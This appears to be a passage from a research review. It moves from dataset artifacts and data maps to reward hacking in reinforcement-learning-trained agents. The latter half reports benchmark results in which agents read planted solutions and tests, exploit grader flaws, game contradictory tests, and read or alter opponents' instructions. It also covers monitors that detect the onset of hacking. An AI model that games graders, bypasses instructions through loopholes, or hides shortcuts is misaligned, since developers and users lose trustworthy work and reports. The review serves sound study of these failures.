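Swayamdipta and colleagues used RoBERTa to map WinoGrande, SNLI, MultiNLI and QNLI, a question-answering dataset. In all four, most examples have high confidence and low variability, and the researchers call these easy to learn. Examples with low confidence and low variability are called hard to learn, because the model keeps getting them wrong. Those with high variability are called ambiguous. These terms describe the model's behavior, so an "ambiguous" example may be clear to a person.

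An example's confidence, μ, limits its variability. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, variability can't exceed √(μ(1 − μ)). An example with a confidence of 0.95 has a variability of at most 0.22, while one with a confidence of 0.5 can reach 0.5. This is why the maps have an arched shape, with the ambiguous examples in the middle.

### Training on one region at a time

To find out what each region contributes, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained new copies of RoBERTa on thirds of WinoGrande chosen in different ways. They tested each copy on WinoGrande's evaluation questions and, as the out-of-distribution test, on WSC, an older set of similar puzzles. The WinoGrande scores are lower because its evaluation questions had gone through AFLite.

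| Training data | WinoGrande | WSC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Third selected by AFLite | 76.8% | 86.6% |
| Third with the lowest confidence | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Third with the highest variability | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the most ambiguous third of the dataset gave better results on WSC than training on all of it. The gain was only 1.6 points, but the other datasets showed the same pattern. With QNLI, accuracy on a test designed to mislead such models rose from 81.7% to 83.9%.

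Artifacts could explain this. A model quickly learns a telltale word and then keeps correctly labeling the examples that contain it, so those examples should end up in the easy region. Leaving that region out would then weaken the pattern. However, the experiment didn't measure how many easy examples contain artifacts, and neither a data map nor AFLite can distinguish those examples from ones the model gets right by reasoning.

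The easy examples were also necessary. A model trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande or less stayed at chance level, even after restarts, although it could learn from random samples of the same size. Replacing a tenth of that 17% with easy examples was enough to make training work, but replacing many more made the results worse.

The hard region is less reliable as training data. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on the hardest third of SNLI and got a test accuracy of 91.8%, close to the 92.0% from all the data. Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022), in *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, repeated the experiment with DistilRoBERTa, a smaller model. They got 88.9% with the most ambiguous third and 89.8% with all the data, but only 58.6% with the hardest third. They suspect that wrong labels were partly responsible. The two hardest thirds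 also contain different examples, because each team drew the map with its own model.

There is good evidence that label errors collect in the hard region. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's examples, all of them easy ones, and retrained the model. The flipped examples moved to low confidence. The team then trained a simple classifier to recognize flipped labels from confidence alone and ran it on the original datasets. It flagged 31 of 40,000 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the existing labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or unclear, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%.

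This matches what Zhang and colleagues found in SWE-Gym, where tests that reject correct work were concentrated among the tasks their model never solved. In both settings, some of the items a model always fails are sound but difficult, so somebody has to inspect them before deleting any.

### Measuring difficulty in bits

A data map requires a record of the whole training run. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, proposed a measure that needs only two finished models. One, g′, trains on the dataset as usual. The other, g, trains with every input replaced by an empty string ∅, so it can learn only how common each label is. The pointwise V-information of an example is

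PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y),

where V stands for the type of model. The result is the number of bits by which seeing the input helps the model predict the label. With three equally common labels, g gives each a probability of 1/3. If g′ gives the right label 0.9, the PVI is 1.43 bits. If g′ gives it 0.1, the PVI is −1.74 bits, which means that the model would have done better without the input. Some of the examples with the lowest values turned out to be mislabelled.

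Average PVI measures how easy a dataset is for a given model. It can also extend a partial-input baseline by measuring how many bits of usable information remain when the model gets only part of the input. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that in a popular hate speech dataset, 50 offensive words contained most of the information BERT could use. For an agent, one could compare the logarithms of its pass rates with and without the instruction. But many agents never pass a task without its instruction, and the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined.

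### From label probabilities to pass rates

An agent's work has no single correct label, so the closest equivalent to the probability a model assigns to that label is the pass rate, which estimates the probability that the grader will accept a rollout. To draw the map for agents, a researcher could save several checkpoints during training and run several rollouts of every task at each one. The mean pass rate across checkpoints would replace confidence, and the standard deviation of the pass rates would replace variability. Correctness needs no separate counterpart because a pass rate is already a share of successes.

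Variability has to come from differences between checkpoints. With rewards of 0 and 1, the spread of rollouts at a single checkpoint adds nothing to the pass rate p, because the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), as in the calculation of GRPO's credits. Every task with a pass rate of 25% would have a standard deviation of 0.43, and all tasks would lie on one curve.

Here are four invented tasks with eight rollouts at each of five checkpoints:

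| Task | Pass rates | Mean | Variability across checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.375, 0.625, 0.5, 0.25, 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| D | 0, 0, 0.125, 0.875, 1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Taking the spread across checkpoints separates C from D, whereas pooling all 40 rollouts of each task would give them nearly equal spreads of 0.50 and 0.49.

C's variability may just be sampling noise, though. If an agent's true pass rate stayed at one half, its measured pass rate over eight rollouts would still vary between checkpoints, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 8), or 0.18, which is the value in the table. With 64 rollouts per checkpoint, the standard deviation would fall to 0.06. Text researchers don't have this problem, because they can read the model's probability directly. Agent researchers need either many rollouts or a correction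 for chance. Reinforcement learning produces many rollouts, but a training run may not return to the same task often.

The map also doesn't show the order of the pass rates. If D's pass rates were reversed, falling from 1 to 0, the task would land on the same spot, even though the agent would be forgetting how to pass it. The full curve is therefore worth keeping for any task with high variability.

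Each position on the map has an innocent explanation and a worrying one. Task A may be easy, or the agent may have used a shortcut from the start, as with the τ-bench tasks that an agent passes by doing nothing. Task B may be too hard, or its grader may reject correct work. The agent may be equally likely to succeed or fail at task C, or the task's environment may be unreliable. Between the third and fourth checkpoints, the agent may have learned to do task D, or it may have found a flaw in the grader.

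### Learning or a discovered flaw

No analysis of D's rewards could reveal which explanation is right. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a general version of this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic grader checks the model's responses. The proof compares two situations that have the same model, tasks and grader but differ in whether every response the grader accepts is correct. Training depends only on what the grader accepts, so its complete record, including responses, rewards and changes to the model, would have the same distribution in both situations. An alarm based on that record would therefore go off equally often whether or not some accepted responses were wrong.

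The proof assumes that the grader's decisions are the only information anyone has about correctness. People who read the rollouts usually know more, because they know what the task was for. So the result rules out detecting shortcuts from reward statistics alone, but not detecting them by reading the rollouts.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small model with GRPO to replace digits according to given rules, using a grader that checked only part of the answer. After training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test problems, but only 2.2% of all its answers were correct. The setup made this outcome likely because the model had first trained on examples of the error and every prompt contained a misleading hint.

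A held-out check could provide the missing information as a third coordinate on the map. Suppose the researcher applies one to the 16 rollouts of task D that the grader accepted:

| What happened in task D | Rollouts accepted by the grader | Accepted rollouts that pass the held-out check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learned the task | 0, 0, 1, 7, 8 | 0, 0, 1, 7, 8 |
| The agent found a flaw | 0, 0, 1, 7, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |

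The third coordinate is 16/16 in the first case and 1/16 in the second, although the tasks have the same mean and variability. It would also show whether the passes on task A were ever genuine. The claim that such a map would work on real agent tasks is an inference from the measures it combines, but researchers have tested its main component in simpler settings.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran the closest test for individual tasks in *SimHack*. They trained models on nearly a thousand programming problems after planting one of two flaws in the grading, and used hidden tests to sort every rollout into "correct", "hacking" or "other". This let them track how all three rates changed on each problem during training, over 325 runs and more than 19 million rollouts. The models wrote single programs and had no tools to explore with, so these were not full agent tasks.

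*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for written answers to medical and scientific questions. A judging model scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as mentioning a particular side effect. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models checked whether the answers met the criteria that the judge had newly credited. With a weak judge, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The weak judge's scores kept rising, while results on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of their gain.

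However, the panel used the same rubrics as the judge, so it could miss flaws that the rubrics didn't cover. When other models compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's, even when training had used the better judge. The trained model's answers covered more of the points listed in the rubrics but were less accurate and less concise. A held-out check for an agent task could fail in the same way if the same person wrote both the check and the grader and left the same requirement out of both.

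Moya and colleagues went further and used audits to correct training itself. Checking a random quarter of the accepted answers for correctness raised final accuracy from 2.2% to 95.2%. Their audits were always right. Using an imperfect check this way would be risky because the model could learn to satisfy that check too, and researchers would need another check to detect it.

### Selecting tasks by pass rate

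Developers already use pass rates to decide which tasks a model should train on, usually to save computing time by dropping tasks from which GRPO would learn nothing. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a stricter rule that tracks each problem's pass rate and permanently removes the problem once the rate reaches 90%, which improved the final results. This gradually removes problems from the easy region of the data map.

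Other methods use the whole history of a model's accuracy on each problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) trains a model once on a full set of mathematics problems, records its accuracy on each problem in every epoch, and ranks the problems by the variance of those accuracies, which is the square of the variability across checkpoints. Training on a single highly ranked problem worked well, but so did training on many problems with moderate or low variance, which improved results on a standard mathematics test by about 30% or more. Variability was therefore only a rough guide to which problems were useful.

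*LIMR* (2025) compares each problem's reward curve with the average curve of the whole set. If rᵢᵏ is the reward on problem i in epoch k, and r̄ᵏ is the average reward in that epoch, the problem's score is

sᵢ = 1 − Σₖ(rᵢᵏ − r̄ᵏ)² / Σₖ(1 − r̄ᵏ)².

Problems that follow the average closely get scores near 1 and stay in the training set. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), training on 1,389 problems selected this way worked at least as well as training on all 8,523.

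None of these measures can distinguish the two versions of task D. Suppose the average rewards over the five checkpoints are 0.2, 0.3, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.7. LIMR's score is then 0 for task A, 0.30 for B, 0.84 for C and 0.76 for D. Both LIMR's formula and a ranking by variance would favor D over A and B, whether the agent had learned the task or found a flaw. The 90% rule would eventually remove D as mastered. If the agent had found a flaw, this would stop training from reinforcing the shortcut there, but it would also take the flawed task out of the set developers are still examining, and the agent might try the same shortcut elsewhere.

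Pass rates are therefore a poor substitute for checking the tasks. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that a model trained on 3,500 environments chosen at random from an unfiltered collection did worse on average than the paper's own model. Some of the unfiltered environments rewarded agents that had not done the task, and others gave no reward for correct work, so a pass rate could be too high or too low.

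### The order of tasks

A curriculum presents tasks in a planned order, typically from easy to hard. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and moving on to longer ones whenever its performance exceeded 70% over 20 training steps. It learned faster and ended up better at the task than a model that practised on all lengths from the start. Rewards also jumped at the very beginning of training, partly because the model had learned to format its answers as the grader expected. Learning the format is another harmless reason for a sudden rise in reward, and it has little to do with the skill being taught.

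In that experiment, a program could check the spelling exactly, but when a grader has flaws, starting with easy tasks may be a mistake. Deng and colleagues defined the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit a flaw. Onset came earlier with an easy-first order than with many alternatives. They suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the shortcut. This fits GRPO's formula, which gives more credit to a pass when other passes are rare. Onset also came earlier with more rollouts per problem, presumably because a rare shortcut is more likely to turn up in 64 attempts than in 16.

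Pass rates before training didn't predict any of this well. Some models that exploited flaws more often at the start took longer to reach onset. Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator, also called SimHack, that tracks each problem's probabilities of correct, hacking and other rollouts. At every step, it samples simulated rollouts from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities for the sampled problems and for others, using rules fitted to real training runs. After fitting it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, they used it to predict onset for a model with four billion. Its estimates of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the larger model.

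They then used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the same problems. In real training with these orderings, shortcuts took over 96.6% later than the average for four ordinary orderings. One of the ordinary orderings deliberately put the problems most prone to hacking first, so the delay looks longer than it would against random orderings alone. The new orderings also left the flaws in place, so they only delayed the problem.

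The simulator can also estimate how much a shortcut on one problem makes shortcuts on others more likely. Among the three highest-ranked problems, Deng and colleagues found hollow solutions of a type that was rare at first but later dominated training. A data map can't show this effect because it places each example according to only its own history.

### Finding the onset in training records

Without hidden tests, developers have to look for the onset in the training record, where the shape of the curves offers some clues. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of studies with faulty graders, finds that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors a model can exploit tend to make its true performance level off or collapse. Where a model can alter the grader, early attempts may fail and stop, then resume later and succeed. But most of these curves show true performance, which developers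 can't see if they have only the flawed grader.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test bed, CHERRL, in which the right answer is known. A judging model scores each response against a rubric, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response has a planted feature, such as certain words, a polite closing, a fixed layout or self-praise. The researchers can see both scores, but the model trains only on their sum. They set the onset of hacking at the point where the bonus makes up a noticeable part of the average reward and the feature is common among the highest-scoring responses. Both thresholds are matters of judgement, so they tried 12 combinations and took the most frequent result.

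They trained a four-billion-parameter model with GRPO on two datasets, one of instructions and one of health questions, adding a bonus for one of the four features in each run. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. In the other two it never did, probably because it hardly ever produced the feature by chance. Those two runs had an opportunity for reward hacking but no propensity. Training with a bonus could also greatly reduce performance elsewhere. On an instruction-following test, the model scored 31.7% before training, 33.3% after training without a bonus, and 23.7% after training with a bonus for self-praise.

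Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. It tended to come earlier when the planted feature was initially associated with good work. The researchers measured this association with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if successful responses have the feature more often than unsuccessful ones. For instruction following, the ratio was 1.09 for certain words, 0.86 for the layout and 0.53 for self-praise, and onset came at steps 116, 301 and 478. The order was the same for the health questions. A feature that accompanies success gets reinforced along with it, much as a word that often occurs with one label becomes a clue to that label. There were only six runs, though, and the features differ in other ways. For example, the model could produce the fixed layout only 66% of the time even when asked to, and that shortcut spread much more slowly than the others.

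Wang and colleagues then tested whether a language-model agent could find the onset from the training records. It saw the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early responses with late ones, guessed what had changed, and narrowed down when the change began. The best version found the onset in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. The largest error was 82 steps, for the layout, where the onset varied by up to 142 steps depending on the threshold used. Two simpler monitors, which judged samples from 16 fixed points in training, missed three of the six runs. An early version of the agent also looked at too few checkpoints, comparing only the first and last, and put the onset at step 631 instead of 116.

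This doesn't contradict Moya and colleagues' proof, because the agent read the responses and had its own standard for a good answer. It would probably be less effective on a shortcut that leaves no visible trace in the text. It also sometimes got the onset right but the cause wrong. In one run, a version of the agent placed the onset within one step but attributed it to a formatting template, when the planted feature was self-praise.

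The main gap in the evaluation is that all six runs contained reward hacking. The test left out the two runs in which the model ignored the bonus, so it did not measure a false-alarm rate. Developers would need that rate before relying on such a detector, since a model's writing also changes when the model is simply getting better.

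## Paired tests that change only the suspected cue

A model doesn't necessarily use every shortcut in its training data. In SNLI, a model can predict many labels from the hypothesis alone, yet Srikanth and Rudinger found that a model given both sentences still relied largely on the premise. Ordinary test scores can't show which models use a shortcut, because a cue that goes with the right answer in training usually does so in the test set too. A model that follows the cue then gives the same answers as one that does the reasoning. To distinguish them, researchers need examples in which the cue and the reasoning lead to different answers.

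For example, the shoe shop's agent may have learned to refuse new customers instead of checking dates. To find out, a researcher can take a task in which a returning customer has a ten-day-old order, delete the customer's earlier orders, and change nothing else. The rules still allow the exchange, so an agent that now refuses it is responding to the cue. The researcher can also take a task in which a new customer has a forty-day-old order and change the order's age to ten days. This changes the right answer but not the cue, so an agent that refuses in both versions is ignoring the date.

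### Sentences with the same cue and a different answer

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS, the test set that Le Bras and colleagues later used to evaluate filtered training data. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI had learned to predict entailment whenever the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. That rule is right for 89% of such pairs in the training set, where 2,158 are entailments and 261 are not. But it fails when two people swap roles. For example, "The lawyer paid the actor" does not entail "The actor paid the lawyer."

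The researchers wrote 30 sentence templates, half of them for entailments, and generated 1,000 pairs from each. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The best known, BERT, scored 84.1% on MultiNLI's test set. On HANS, all four almost always answered "entailment". On the pairs where that answer was wrong, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would give 50%.

Linguists got 97% of the HANS pairs right and crowd workers got 76%, so the models didn't fail simply because HANS is too hard. The crowd workers were nearly as accurate on non-entailments as on entailments, so they weren't following the rule. BERT also had the necessary grammar, since other tests had shown that it can distinguish subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data. When they added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS, most of the models did very well on it. But the added data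 could create a new shortcut. In one experiment, it included passive sentences that were not entailments but left out a type of passive that was. BERT then got every pair of the missing type wrong, probably because it had learned that passives are never entailments.

HANS consists of artificial sentences that target one family of shortcuts. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that dataset designers edit their own test examples instead. An expert makes small edits to an example that usually change the right answer, and the edited versions form the example's contrast set. They keep most of the original wording, along with any artifacts in it. In one dataset, the task is to judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true. If a true sentence mentions two dogs face to face, changing "two" to "three" makes it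 false. A model is consistent on an example if it gets the original and every edited version right.

The researchers did this for ten datasets, including these four:

| Dataset | Task | Original score | Score on edited versions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Judge whether a film review is favorable | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% |
| NLVR2 | Check a sentence against two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1% |
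| DROP | Answer questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| UD English | Decide which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3% |

Some of the edits to DROP added a reasoning step, so harder questions could explain part of the model's 25.7-point loss. However, the model scored 67.5 on those edits and only 47.3 on edits that changed the order of events. The crowd workers who wrote DROP's questions had usually asked about events in the order the text describes them, so the model lost more where the edits broke a known artifact. People tested on four of the datasets lost only 0.4 to 6.8 points.

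A contrast set can show that a model fails near a given example, but a good score doesn't prove that the model understands the task. Gardner and colleagues call this "solely negative predictive power". The experts who write the edits may not have thought of the one that would make the model fail.

Edited examples can also serve as training data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used SNLI pairs in which one sentence had been revised to change the label. In an invented example, the premise is that a band is playing on stage, and the hypothesis "Nobody is making music" is a contradiction. If the premise is changed to say that the concert hall is empty and silent, the same hypothesis becomes an entailment. "Nobody" now occurs with both labels, so it no longer predicts either one. A model that saw only hypotheses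 scored 69% on SNLI, but 44% when the researchers retrained it on a mix of original and revised pairs.

The revisions also helped models that saw both sentences:

| Training data | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on pairs with a revised premise |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% |
| 8,300 original and revised pairs | 73.5% | 64.6% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% |

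Training on 8,300 mixed pairs gave higher accuracy on revised premises than training on 500,000 ordinary ones. Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the revisers' style, since the same procedure produced the revised training and test pairs. Training on the mixed pairs also lowered accuracy on original pairs by about four points compared with training on the same number of ordinary pairs, which is expected if the mixed data made the artifacts less useful.

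### A label that makes an agent search

The closest experiment with agents is in *Spurious Tool Use*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter model on 500 factual and 500 mathematics questions. The agent could search the web or run Python code, and it earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers attached a cue to every question of one kind. In one training run, each factual question began with a line that looked like a label from a web index but contained no information about whether the question needed a search.

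After training, the agent answered each mathematics question with the cue and without it. Web searches are of no use for these questions, so the cue's effect is

Δ = (search rate with the cue) − (search rate without the cue).

Three cues that suggest looking something up had the following effects. DeepMath supplied the mathematics questions used in training, and GSM8K is a separate set of mathematics problems.

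| Cue on the factual training questions | DeepMath, with / without | Δ | GSM8K, with / without | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% / 2.7% | +19.9 | 40.1% / 0.9% | +39.2 |
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 23.4% / 1.7% | +21.7 | 9.5% / 0.0% | +9.5 |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | +7.7 | 21.3% / 1.2% | +20.1 |

Before training, no cue changed the search rate by more than 0.4 points. After training on the same questions without a cue, the largest change was 1.8 points. The habit therefore came from the pairing of cue and question type, and it carried over to problems the agent hadn't trained on.

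A grader that checks only the final answer could easily miss this habit. On GSM8K, the agent trained with the web-index label got 83.0% right when the label was present and 84.4% when it was absent, even though its search rate differed by 39 points. The instruction about tags lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the cue indicated a factual question, using the instruction about tags. The effect on DeepMath was 21.7 points when all the training questions with the cue were factual, 12.1 points at 90%, and 11.7 points at 80%. It was zero at 70%, about 1 point at 60%, and about 2 points at 50%. The threshold was therefore between 70% and 80%. Real artifacts can exceed it, as the word-overlap rule in MultiNLI does. But the z-statistic also flags common words that occur with one of three labels 37% of the time instead of 33%. A cue can therefore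 be a clear artifact by that test but too weak to affect an agent, at least in a short training run.

Cues that suggest programming, such as a code notebook header, did not have a similar effect when attached to the mathematics questions. They hardly changed how often the agent ran Python on factual questions from the training source. The researchers suggest this is because an agent can link a cue only to a tool it has learned to use well. Over the 30 training steps, the agent's accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics.

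The programming cues might also have been weaker, so the researchers swapped the cues between the two types of question. The programming cues raised unneeded searches by at most 3.5 points when attached to factual questions, and the search-related cues didn't lead to extra use of Python when attached to mathematics questions. It seems that a cue triggers unneeded tool use only if the agent has learned the tool and the cue suggests it. But the comparison included only one well-learned tool and one poorly learned tool, which differ in other ways. For instance, if the agent could often do the mathematics without Python, the programming cues would have appeared with Python use less often than the search-related cues appeared with searching. Training until the agent had mastered both tools would be a better test.

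To remove the habit, Yang and colleagues had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every call that wasn't. A correct answer earned 0.5 after one unnecessary search and nothing after two. The penalty reduced the effect of each of the three cues to at most 0.3 points without lowering overall accuracy in mathematics. These results cover questions that need no search, so they don't show whether the penalty also made the agent search less when a factual question required it.

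The experiment is small and artificial. It used one model, a thousand questions and one training run per condition, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between runs. An effect of 39 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the threshold between 70% and 80% could easily move with another model or a longer run. The researchers also chose cues that suggest a tool and made them nearly perfect predictors. The result shows that an artifact in an instruction can change an agent's actions, but not how often ordinary task writers leave artifacts that have this effect.

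### Data that rewards a bad method

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in the data given to agents. An agent gets a table of numbers and has to write a program that predicts one column from the others. It can test the program any number of times on a public test set. The researchers then score the same program on a hidden test set without the shortcut.

In one task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a customer or a device, and the value to predict is

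y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise,

where βᵀx is a pattern that the program can learn from the features x, and bₑ is an amount specific to entity e. The pattern and the entity amounts each account for 40% of the variance in y, and noise accounts for the remaining 20%. A program that learns the pattern perfectly leaves 60% of the variance unexplained. But every entity in the public test set also has four rows in the training set. Averaging their values captures the pattern and the entity amount together, and leaves only about 25% unexplained: 20% from the noise in the new row and 5% from the noise in the average. This reduces the typical public error by about a third. It doesn't work on the held-out set, where all the entities are new.

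The second task has near-duplicate rows in the training and public test sets, so a program can copy the answers. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no honest method can beat 50% in the long run. Seven agents attempted these tasks in 1,258 runs, and two language models judged whether each final program was a case of reward hacking. Averaged over both judges, the reward hacking rate was 57.1% overall, with 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-duplicate task and 16.3% on the coin-flip task. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%, but it logged no experiments in over half its runs.

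The gap between public and held-out scores fits these judgments. The median accuracy gap was 25 points for programs labeled as reward hacking and half a point for the others. This isn't independent confirmation, though, because the judges saw the held-out scores.

A gap can also arise without any intention to cheat. The smallest coin-flip task has 20 public test rows, and a program that guesses at random has a 5.8% chance of getting at least 14 right. An agent that tries 20 unrelated programs and keeps the best one therefore has about a 70% chance of reporting at least 70% accuracy. The judges were told to count such "ordinary optimization" as reward hacking if the final program had the expected gap. The 57.1% is therefore a better measure of how often solutions were spurious than of how often agents cheated deliberately.

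Deliberate cheating was probably common too. In 59% of the runs that both judges labeled as reward hacking, the agent had named the specific shortcut or questioned its own method. Half of all runs included a warning that a higher score doesn't count if it depends on leaked data, duplicates or overlapping entities, which describes the planted shortcuts fairly closely. The warning lowered the rate by only 6.2 points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, while four of the other models showed no significant change. All seven models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, which hardly ever cheated in Gray Swan's scenarios, so these rates may be out of date.

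### Answers left where agents can find them

The judging model is a weak point in such experiments. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid it by planting shortcuts whose use a program can detect. They add a simulated file system to text-based games and define, for each planted shortcut h,

h(o, a) = 1 if action a, taken after observation o, uses the shortcut, and 0 otherwise.

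An attempt counts as a hack if h equals 1 at any step. In Wordle, the agent has to guess a five-letter word, and a file in the system contains the answer. Other games have a bug in their rules, or a file that reveals or changes an opponent's instructions.

Twelve models used a planted shortcut in 17.2% of attempts on average, but the rate varied widely by type of shortcut. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution, yet it used a planted bug in 28% of attempts. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of attempts and changed them in 5.7%. A low rate for one type of shortcut is therefore poor evidence of a low rate for another.

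For the terminal version, Efroni and co-authors took the 89 tasks of a revised Terminal-Bench and added a folder named "admin" to each. It contains the reference solution and the grader's tests, and a program records whether the agent opens them. The researchers ran each agent on the same tasks with five different prompts:

| Agent | No warning | Vague warning not to exploit flaws | Warning about a leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
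|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Only one sentence changes from column to column, so each row is a paired test of the warning. Efroni and co-authors consider the vague warning the most realistic, because designers who knew about a flaw would remove it. That warning roughly halved the rate for four of the agents, but Gemini's rate went up.

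Naming the folder worked much better than *BAITBENCH*'s warning, even though that warning also named the shortcuts. An agent can obey a ban on a folder without understanding the reason for the ban, but to avoid overlapping entities, it has to notice that its method depends on them. In one run, though, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the folder ban covered reading the files but not running them.

The program records exactly what an agent opened, but not why. On one task without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, which contained a full solution. It reported this at the end and offered to redo the work without them. That run counts as a hack, but it is very different from one in which an agent copies the solution and hides that it did.

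### Tests that no honest solution can pass

In *BAITBENCH* and the hack-verifiable environments, an agent can usually still do the task properly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes that possibility. It takes coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and changes a test so that it contradicts the instruction. An instruction might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while the test requires it to reject 7. The agent's prompt gives the instruction priority over the test, so any pass shows that the agent has cheated. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked that both the project's original fix and the unmodified code failed the changed tests.

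With a single changed test, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench ones. In another version, the tests contradict each other as well as the instruction. GPT-5 passed 92% of those LiveCodeBench tasks when the loosest prompt asked it to pass all the tests, but only 1% when the strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On the harder-to-control SWE-bench tasks, letting GPT-5 hand a faulty task to a human reduced its pass rate from 54% to 9%. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 may therefore have cheated so often partly because it had no acceptable way to give up.

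*ImpossibleBench* can also be used to test judging models, because every passing rollout is known to be a cheat. Two Claude models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In some missed cases, the agent had said it was keeping the program compatible with older versions. *BAITBENCH*'s judges had an easier task because they were given descriptions of the planted shortcuts and the held-out scores.

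Models rank differently on these tests. Efroni and co-authors ran four of their models on *ImpossibleBench*, where cheating rates ranged from 78% to 100%, and on EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking in coding, where none exceeded 2%. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the terminal tasks but least often on *ImpossibleBench*. A single "cheating rate" for a model would therefore be misleading. Reading a leaked solution and writing code to satisfy a wrong test may be separate tendencies.

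### Trying to train a model to cheat

Nearly all these results describe finished models, so they don't show how training on a flawed environment changes a model. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the AI research organization EleutherAI, describes an attempt to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning. EleutherAI assembled about 750 coding problems with 26 types of flaw. Each flawed grader has a secure counterpart, and the difference between their scores measures hacking.

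The researchers trained models from the Qwen 3 family, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many variations of the method. The models were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless the prompt told them to look for flaws. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about a fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the apparent hacks in that run were genuine attempts at the task whose errors the flawed grader's tests missed.

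The models may have tried the shortcuts too rarely for training to reinforce them. If a model tries a shortcut in one rollout out of 200, only about 4% of eight-rollout groups (1 − 0.995⁸) will contain it, and the rest can't reinforce it. EleutherAI doesn't report how often its models tried each shortcut before training, so this is only a possible explanation.

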